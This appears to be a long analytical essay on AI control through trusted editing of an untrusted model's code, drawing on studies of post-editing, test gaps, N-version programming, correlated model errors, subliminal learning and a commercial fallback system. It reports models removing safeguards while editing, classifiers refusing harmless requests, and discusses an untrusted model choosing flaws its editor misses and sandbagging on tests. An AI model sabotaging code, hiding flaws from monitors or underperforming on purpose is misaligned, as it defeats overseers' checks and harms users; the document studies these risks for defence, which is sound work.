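Two sentences accounted for more than half of the errors that the students left in. In one, the English text says that Gil Amelio "turned to" the company NeXT, meaning he went to it for help, but the translation said that he moved there. The students changed this sentence less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the mistake. The other sentence says that Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the translation said that he "became a member". The students changed this sentence more than average, but many of their changes were wrong. Some wrote that Jobs had invested money, which makes some sense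 but isn't what the English text says.

Yamada attributes this to the newer system making the same kinds of mistakes as the students. Misunderstood meaning was the most common error both in its draft and in the students' own translations. The older system's draft also contained many untranslated words and overly literal phrases, which are easy for a person to spot. Professionals seem to have similar trouble with meaning. In a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes, which Yamada cites, editors corrected 85% of the errors in translations from English into Italian but left relatively many errors of meaning.

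In a long document, an editor may fix a flaw in some places and miss it in others. *APEX-VW* (2026), which introduces a collection of edited healthcare translations, describes how a badly translated term can recur many times, and translators correcting each instance may overlook some. Their software generally repeats a new correction only where the wording is the same or nearly the same. A trusted model can search a whole program for a faulty line faster than a person can, but it may also miss some instances of a mistake that appears in different forms.

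Some traces of a draft remain after editing even when every sentence is correct. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared edited machine translations with human translations written from scratch, across three datasets and five language pairs. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total. For subtitles translated from English into German, the raw machine translations scored 10.9% lower than the human ones, and the edited versions scored 3.9% lower. In the five comparisons where the raw and edited translations came from the same systems, between about a fifth and 70% of the machine's shortfall remained after editing. The edited texts also followed the word order of the original language more closely than the human translations did.

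These figures are rough. In the subtitle collection, for example, professionals did the editing, while volunteers may have written the human translations. A narrow vocabulary also isn't an error, and Toral notes that edited translations usually contain no more mistakes than human ones. But the results show that editors who correct a draft's errors keep much of its overall character. Likewise, an editor that patches the billing program will keep the way the draft divides work between functions. If two of those functions conflict, correcting each one separately won't fix the conflict.

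### Why passing a test says little about what the test omits

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) includes omission among the errors it uses to compare groups of editors. Translators can find an omission by comparing the draft with the original text. Someone editing a program has only the request to compare it with, and the request may not mention the missing part, so developers rely heavily on tests.

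A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the shop tests the invoice function on orders of 1, 3 and 12 items. The function gives the same totals with or without the check for negative quantities, so both versions pass. If a fifth of the drafts lack the check and are otherwise as good as the rest, a fifth of the drafts that pass will lack it too. Counting how many lines the tests run doesn't reveal the flaw, because a missing check has no line to run.

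*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured how much ordinary tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where an AI system's repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The researchers ran additional tests on 11,041 passing repairs from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025, and 2,184 repairs (about a fifth) failed.

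In one task, a program had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 repairs passed even though they would have failed on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected repairs by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

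Some of the rejected repairs may have been right. The additional tests used the developers' own repair as a model answer, and for 53 of the 500 tasks the researchers found tests that demanded some peculiarity of that answer. They corrected these tests before counting. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows how hard such cases can be to settle. Its tool, PatchDiff, searches for inputs on which an AI's repair behaves differently from the developers' repair. It found such inputs for 260 of the 877 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the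 input.

Tests also become weaker evidence once an editor has used them to guide its work. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 176 of GPT-4o's repairs passed tests that a model had written, but 58 of those failed a hidden set. After GPT-4o revised its repairs using the visible tests, 198 passed them, but 71 of those failed the hidden set. The revision produced a net gain of 22 repairs that passed the visible tests, but only 9 that passed both sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were similar, with net gains of 22 and 8.

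### Specifications that are true but incomplete

A developer can state a postcondition, a rule that the result must always obey, instead of choosing single inputs. For the invoice function, it might be "the total equals the sum of price times quantity, less discounts, plus tax". A trusted model could write such rules and then check the draft against them.

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests how well models write postconditions for 420 functions from open-source projects. Each function has, on average, more than 20 faulty versions, made for instance by changing a condition or a returned value. A set of postconditions counts as correct if the real function never violates it during the project's tests. It is complete if it is correct and every faulty version violates it.

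| Model | Correct (%) | Complete (%) | Share of the correct sets that were complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4 | 9.4 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 4.4 | 40 |

For four of the five models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most correct sets, but two thirds of them failed to reject at least one faulty version. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But with a short guide to the notation, Claude's share of correct sets rose to 81.4% and its share of complete ones only to 28.3%, which suggests that the gap won't close by itself as correctness improves.

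Zhang and Zhai looked at 50 cases in which a correct set of rules written by GPT-5 or Claude had missed a faulty version of a function. In 78% of them, the rules put too few limits on the function's return value, which was often a single number or piece of text. For the invoice function, such a rule would be "the total is a number with at most two decimal places", which is true of a correct total but also of −60.

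An editor checking a suspicious draft would face a harder task than these models did. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the models could read the code of a function that was known to work. An editor has to start from the request, because if it derives its rules from a flawed draft, it may write the flaw into them. The gap between correct and complete sets of rules was widest in the version closest to this, where the models saw only a written description. The benchmark also leaves out any faulty code that passed the project's own tests, so a set can count as complete and still miss the kind of flaw that those tests miss.

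### What repeated edits add

Each round of repeated editing can introduce new flaws. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten C and Java programs in which neither experts nor automatic tools had found a security flaw. They had GPT-4o "improve" each program over ten rounds, with no person checking the code between rounds. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. The programs averaged 2.1 security flaws each in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

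The number of flaws depended heavily on what the researchers asked for. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed led to 124, and vague requests for better code led to 67. Requests to improve security, which are closest to what a trusted editor would receive, led to 38. In one case, GPT-4o made a function faster by removing the check that stops it from using memory outside its limits. When asked to improve security, it often added several layers of encryption or checking, with subtle flaws in how the layers interacted. An editor reviewing each layer separately might find it reasonable.

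The experiment used only one model and had no comparison with human programmers, who also introduce flaws when they add features. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran similar ten-round sequences on 24 programs and counted flaws with a scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more flaws than they started with. The figure was still 28.6% when the request was to improve security.

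Three other models did better, though the researchers counted only serious flaws for these. The number of serious flaws rose in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number fell slightly for the last two. The risk of repeated editing therefore seems to vary a lot between models, so a developer would have to measure it for the chosen editor.

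Most editing systems would also need fewer than ten rounds. Shukla and colleagues found that 27% of the rounds that asked for security made the program safer, and most of these were among the first three. They recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code, which would be a sensible limit for a trusted editor too.

### Flaws placed on purpose

All of these figures are for accidental flaws, which occur regardless of what the editor is good at catching. An untrusted model that inserts flaws on purpose could choose kinds the editor tends to miss. Suppose an editor misses 5% of one kind of flaw and 80% of another, and four in five accidental flaws are of the first kind. Then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of accidental flaws survive. If every deliberate flaw were of the second kind, 80% of them would survive. In the earlier example, where the system flagged 60% of harmful drafts,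 this would raise the share of harmful drafts that still do harm from 0.52 to 0.88.

That is a worst case, because a deliberate flaw has to serve some purpose, which limits the untrusted model's choice of flaws, and the model may not know what its editor tends to miss. But survival rates for accidental flaws probably understate how often sabotage would survive. A developer who reports a separate rate for each kind of flaw at least shows how bad the worst case could be.

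### What defences cost

Asking for simpler work is probably the easiest defence. In the experiment by Shukla and colleagues, programs that were 10% more complex had about 14% more security flaws on average, though this doesn't prove that the complexity caused them. Longer functions were also harder to specify. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote postconditions from the code alone, 38.8% of its sets were complete for functions under 20 lines, but only 7.6% for functions of 40 lines or more.

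A simpler program may be slower or have fewer features, which gives up some of the stronger model's advantage before the editing starts. Splitting a long program into short functions also creates more places where two functions can conflict. It is safer to ask the untrusted model for a simple draft than to have the editor simplify a complicated one, because the editor's simplifying carries the same danger as a rebuild. In one of the examples from Chen and colleagues, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked user input.

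A stricter specification helps most with omissions. If the shop states that a negative quantity is a return and must refer to an earlier order, the editor can check the draft for that rule and notice that it's missing. But somebody has to know the rule and write it down. Zhang and Zhai had a model write the reference postconditions for their benchmark, and two experts revised any that failed to reject a faulty version.

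Wider tests are more practical when a correct version already exists. Yu and colleagues spent only about $5 for each task on which their additional tests caught a faulty repair, but they had the developers' own repair to work from. The shop needs a new billing program because it doesn't have a correct one. Without a correct version to compare against, tests tend to reject good work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used model-written tests to select among AI repairs. Only 47.8% of the repairs that passed were right, and four fifths of the right repairs failed. More tests also take longer to run, and in another experiment from the audit this left less time to search for repairs and reduced the number of correct ones.

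A second check after the edit is the only one of these defences aimed directly at new flaws, and how well it works depends on what it looks for. Chen and colleagues compared several checks on edits by GPT-5-Nano, rejecting any edit that failed. At the end, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code for security problems that the scanner can't detect, such as a missing safeguard. The table shows the share of sequences that ended with more problems than they started with.

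| Check after each edit | More serious flaws, by the scanner (%) | More hidden flaws, by the AI reviewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Scanner | 0 | 20.8 |
| Tests | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| Scanner and tests | 0 | 12.5 |
| Scanner, tests and a list of protected safeguards | 0 | 2.1 |

When the scanner was the only check, its count looked perfect, but the reviewer found hidden losses more often than with no check. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. The difference is about eight sequences in 96, so it may also be partly chance. The results show more clearly that neither the scanner nor the tests reduced the hidden losses.

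The last row shows the researchers' own method. Before each edit, it lists the program's safeguards, such as checks on what users enter, and it rejects any edit that removes one without an equivalent replacement. It also limits the size of each edit. This worked far better, but only 77% of the requested changes were completed, compared with 100% when edits weren't checked. For trusted editing, the list is also limited because it can protect only safeguards that are already in the draft. If the draft had never included the check for negative quantities, the list wouldn't reveal that it was missing.

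A person can do the second check instead, but people often disagree about whether a repair is right. In a study by Le and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues include in their audit, 35 professional developers judged 189 repairs, with five developers per repair, and all five agreed on only 118.

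## Fresh drafts and independent editors

An editor with a single draft of the invoice function has to think of negative quantities by itself. With three drafts, it can run them all on the same orders, including some unusual ones, and compare the results. If two drafts reject a quantity of −3 and the third returns a total of −60, the difference shows the editor where the problem is.

A system can also use resampling to choose one of several drafts, such as the one with the lowest suspicion score, or have the editor merge them into a new version. The small grammar corrector, for instance, did better with five of PaLM's drafts than with one. Merging programs is riskier than merging sentences, because two good drafts may follow different rules for returns, and a mixture can fail where either draft alone would have worked.

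The system can also choose an output by comparing the drafts and taking the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency, using answers from a model that works through the same question several times. Programs that do the same job rarely match line for line, so the system has to compare their results instead. For each order, the shop would charge the total that most of the versions calculate.

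### When more drafts help

Suppose each draft lacks the check with probability 0.1, and the drafts are independent, so a flaw in one doesn't change the odds for the others. The probability that at least two of three drafts lack the check is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The first term covers the three ways that exactly two drafts can have the flaw, and the second covers the case where all three drafts have it.

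But the flaw may have a common cause. If the shop's request doesn't mention returns and the model reads it the same way every time, either all three drafts lack the check or none does. The vote then leaves the probability at 0.1. The middle row of the table shows a mixture, in which every draft has the flaw in 5% of tasks and the flaw appears at random in the other tasks.

| Cause of the flaw | One draft | Majority of three | Majority of five |
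|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Half common | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Common | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the mixed case, no number of drafts can bring the probability below 0.05. Voting can make the result worse if most drafts have the flaw. If the model omits the check in 60% of its drafts, at least two out of three drafts will lack it about 65% of the time.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. Let each of N answers be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of right answers is then

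p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

If the drafts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of drafts, N, grows. At ρ = 0.5, it never falls below half the variance of a single draft, so averaging a hundred drafts reduces variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

Independence matters even more when the system chooses drafts by their suspicion score. In the earlier example, the system flagged 1,000 of 10,000 drafts, and 40 of the other 9,000 were harmful. Suppose it requests a new draft each time it flags one, until one passes. If the new drafts are independent of the old ones, about 44 of the 10,000 released drafts will be harmful. Editing left 52 and slightly lowered usefulness, whereas resampling would keep it at about 80.

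Now suppose the cause lies in the task, so that every draft for the same 100 tasks is harmful. Each new draft then has another 40% chance of passing, and if the system resamples until a draft passes, all 100 tasks will eventually end with a harmful output. Even one new draft for each rejected one would raise the number from 40 to 64. So resampling could do better than editing or much worse, depending on whether the drafts are independent.

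### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced the same question about human programmers decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems use two versions and only compare their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions that the Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected itself, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. In a Swedish railway system, a mismatch turned the signals red.

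Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it. The program uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while their individual failure rates predict about 126 such tests if the versions failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

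About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved versions from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. The missing check for negative quantities is a similar omission.

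Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and they didn't think the specification was to blame. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If that is right, testing or editing each draft before a vote removes many of the flaws the vote would have caught anyway.

The experiment covered only one problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they complained of inaccurate statements by critics.

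A recent repetition with AI supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs had the same error. To decide whether a circle of a given size could contain three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle.

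Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of the failures by single versions. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, probably because two of their members shared a mistake.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

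Those agents used models from several companies, but a developer who resamples asks the same model again. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and discarded those that failed three basic tests. Letting three of the remaining programs vote raised the chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all three came from the same model, the figure was 27%, and a vote of five did no better.

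If the same 27% applied to a flaw that occurs in a tenth of drafts, the probability that a majority of three drafts had the flaw would be 0.08, compared with 0.028 if the drafts were independent. This is a rough guide because Nogueira and colleagues measured whole programs, not single flaws. Changing the prompt barely helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, and a negative quantity is more like those inputs than like an ordinary order.

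Using different models helps, but they still share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. The Helm data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the HuggingFace data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with a third of the time by chance. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies.

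Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also takes into account which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

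Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. This may be because multiple-choice questions allow only a few wrong answers, while programs can fail in many more ways. Errors in the answer key may also contribute, since they make good models appear to share a mistake. The code results are probably the better guide to the invoice function, although no combination of models came close to failing independently.

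A mixed group also includes votes from its weakest models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

If every model is wrong, neither voting nor choosing among them can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this happened on 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. It also points out that comparing models in pairs can't reveal how often all of them fail. If three models each miss half the questions, and the errors of any two look independent, all three could still fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

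Shared mistakes also affect how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, and the effect was strongest for small judges. Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama-3.1-70B scored ten percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

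Kim and colleagues describe a second problem. A judge that relies on its own answers underrates any model more accurate than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever it would have got the question wrong. The untrusted model is supposed to be more accurate than the trusted editor, so the editor would tend to "correct" the parts that the untrusted model got right and the editor would have got wrong.

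### Reasons to trust the editor

A developer usually trusts an editor because of its limited ability, its longer record, or its known training.

The argument from limited ability relies on tests in which the model fails to plan and hide a flaw. One objection is that a model may recognise a test and perform below its real ability, which Casper and Mindermann call sandbagging. This seems less likely in a weak model, but the developer's evidence that the model is weak comes from such tests. A more practical objection is that letting a flaw through takes no ability. If the editor leaves in a harmful line because it doesn't understand it, the harm is the same as if it had left the line in on purpose.

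A longer record is better evidence, but ruling out rare failures takes a very long one. Suppose an editor has handled 10,000 drafts without making a harmful change. If those drafts are a fair sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million drafts without a harmful change. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Using several versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, since experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

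An invoice function doesn't have to meet that standard. The bigger problem for the shop is that the sample stops being representative when the untrusted model changes. An editor with a perfect record on last year's drafts may never have edited the kind of code this year's model writes.

When an editor's training is known, the developer chose the training data and can inspect it. But nobody can read all of it, and other models may have written or helped select some of it. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of overseeing AIs a core gap. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, even in safety tests. People may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If one model wrote the editor's training examples and another tested the result, the developer has to trust those models as well.

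### Traits that pass through training data

Training data can also affect a model in ways that someone reading the data wouldn't expect. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it sometimes became much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

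The original experiments found no transfer of traits between models that had started training from different random values. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is that when teacher and student start from the same values, training the student on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher in general, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait. If a developer trained an editor from the untrusted model's own family on that model's drafts, reading the drafts and removing the suspicious ones might therefore not keep an unwanted trait out of the editor.

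Later studies differ on how easily this happens. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% in one case, but only when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. With no opening instruction, it was 12.9%.

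Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained a whole model. They also found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They counted a training run as showing an effect if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with an effect (%) | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
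|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting values and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

These figures come from small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a less reassuring result, with students built on a separately trained model picking up the trait at least as readily as students built on the teacher's own base. The two models split text into tokens the same way, which may have made the transfer easier. An editor from another family is probably safer to train on the untrusted model's drafts, but it can still pick up traits from them.

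It is unclear how far these findings apply to editing. The students in these experiments learned to write the teacher's text, whereas an editor reads the draft and learns to write a corrected version. This seems safer if people write the corrections, but a correction that changes five lines of a 600-line program still contains 595 lines by the untrusted model, so the editor would mostly learn to reproduce them. Aligner's first stage of training, on copying answers, is even closer to how the students were trained. A developer could reduce the risk by skipping that stage and training the editor only on the changed lines, though this would somewhat reduce quality. A preference for wolves is also a much simpler trait than a habit of leaving flaws in invoices, and the animal experiments don't show whether such a habit would pass from one model to another as easily.

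### Choosing an editor that errs differently

Choosing an editor from another company may only modestly reduce the mistakes it shares with the untrusted model. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. On HuggingFace, the difference was 6.6 points, plus another 7.6 if the models shared an architecture. These differences are small compared with average agreement, which was 60% on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace.

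Using an outside model as the editor also weakens one reason to trust it, because the developer usually can't inspect another company's training data. Comma, a model in the Chinese Wall study, was trained on text that anyone can examine, but it performed far worse than Gemini even with Gemini's instructions.

An older or smaller editor from the same company has a longer track record, and more is known about its training. Its mistakes may also overlap less with the untrusted model's, since less accurate models agreed less on their errors. But it makes more mistakes, and the oversight games suggested that it becomes less likely to oversee the stronger model successfully as the gap in ability widens.

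There is some evidence that a weaker model can make up for part of this by knowing different things. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, as in the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The small model got some questions right that the large one got wrong even after training on correct answers. Learning from the small model's labels led the large model to the right answer on 42% of these questions. However, the small models had extra training on each task, so they were more like specialists than ordinary weak models.

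General test scores therefore aren't enough to choose an editor. Suppose one candidate misses 10% of flaws in programs by other models but 40% of those in the untrusted model's drafts, because it tends to overlook the same kinds of flaws as that model. A second candidate misses 25% and 30%, respectively. The second looks worse on an ordinary test but would leave fewer flaws in the shop's software. The developer can compare the two by having them edit the same flawed drafts from the untrusted model and counting the flaws that remain.

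Two editors from different companies could also work in turn. If each misses 20% of flaws independently, only 4% survive both. But if the second misses 60% of the flaws the first missed, 12% survive. The second editor may also spoil good drafts. If each editor spoils 15% of the good drafts it receives, only about 72% come through both edits undamaged. It may be better to have the second editor review the draft without changing it, and to discard the draft if that editor objects.

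## When a weaker model answers instead: fallback in commercial products

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the public a strong model, Claude Fable 5. When a user asks it about certain dangerous subjects, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback provides evidence, from a product in daily use, on how much usefulness a developer loses by passing some of the work to a weaker model, but not on how well a weaker model repairs a stronger one's work, because Opus 4.8 writes its own answers instead of editing Fable 5's.

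Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, but it is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. The main ones are classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they check both the user's request and Fable 5's output. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

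That is how the apps work, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason instead of a replacement answer, unless they have switched on the fallback.

### Why Anthropic trusts the weaker model

Anthropic prefers Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 for these requests because it is less able to help a criminal, not because it is better behaved. In Anthropic's automated tests, both models showed a similar, low level of misaligned behaviour.

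A model can be trusted as the fallback for one subject but not another. Since August, Fable 5 has passed flagged biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5. Opus 5 isn't the fallback for cybersecurity, though. It has its own cyber safeguards and passes flagged exchanges to Opus 4.8, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports.

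All of this guards against users who might misuse the model, whereas trusted editing guards against a model that might sabotage its users. If Fable 5 deliberately left the check for negative quantities out of the shop's invoice function, a classifier that looks for dangerous subjects would be unlikely to flag it. Anthropic's announcements also describe Opus answering the request itself, not rewriting what Fable 5 wrote. There are therefore no edited drafts to check for remaining flaws, and nobody has measured a survival rate for this system.

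### How often the fallback happens

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate was much higher for some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, had early access and recorded the fallback in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from other testers.

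| Kind of work | Share with a fallback or refusal | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| All users' sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Ten tests combined (Intelligence Index) | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Difficult exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Command-line programming (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 20.9% | Anthropic |
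| Long tasks for AI agents (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% | The test's evaluators |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and these tests include more science and security than most people's work. But the average of under 5% was clearly a poor guide to what a biologist would experience, since Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

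Many of these requests were harmless. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists complaints from users, including one whose request to edit a security specialist's résumé was refused. (The 5% in the title is really the share of sessions with any fallback, not the share of greetings that Fable 5 blocked.)

Anthropic expected false alarms because it deliberately set the classifiers to flag requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. This safety margin was larger than in any earlier launch. At first the system blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

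A cautious threshold does less damage when a weaker model answers than when nobody does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, where far fewer questions set off the safeguards, the two scores were almost the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%.

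### What changed after the launch

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, after the US government restricted it over a reported weakness in its cyber safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted it would. False alarms later became less frequent for people asking about biology.

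Anthropic's classifiers treat a search for security flaws as ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both do it, and ambiguous requests go to the weaker model. The shop could find the missing check in its invoice function by asking how a dishonest customer could cheat its checkout, but that request might go to the weaker model.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should allow and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it missed.

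According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a successor, many flagged requests still go to Opus models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards, so Anthropic now relies partly on knowing who the user is.

### When the switch interrupts a task

In a long task, the stronger model may have done a lot of work before the weaker one takes over. The programming tests in the system card suggest that switching models can lower scores considerably. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards and Fable 5 with them, so the difference between their scores is roughly the effect of the fallback.

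On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Even with its safeguards, Fable 5 kept about 97% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three models scored 82.7%, 84.3% and 88% respectively, so Fable 5 kept only about 30% of the lead.

Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials and continued to the end of the task. If those trials had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about

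88 − 0.209 × (88 − 82.7) = 86.9.

Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. Some of that may be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks, with five attempts at each. But the stronger model probably also had its largest lead on the flagged tasks. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at some cybersecurity work, and one of the classifiers flags cybersecurity. Changing models halfway may also lower the score, because Opus 4.8 has to continue a plan it didn't make. The earlier arithmetic assumed that flagged drafts were of average difficulty, and a developer who assumed the same here would have underestimated the loss.

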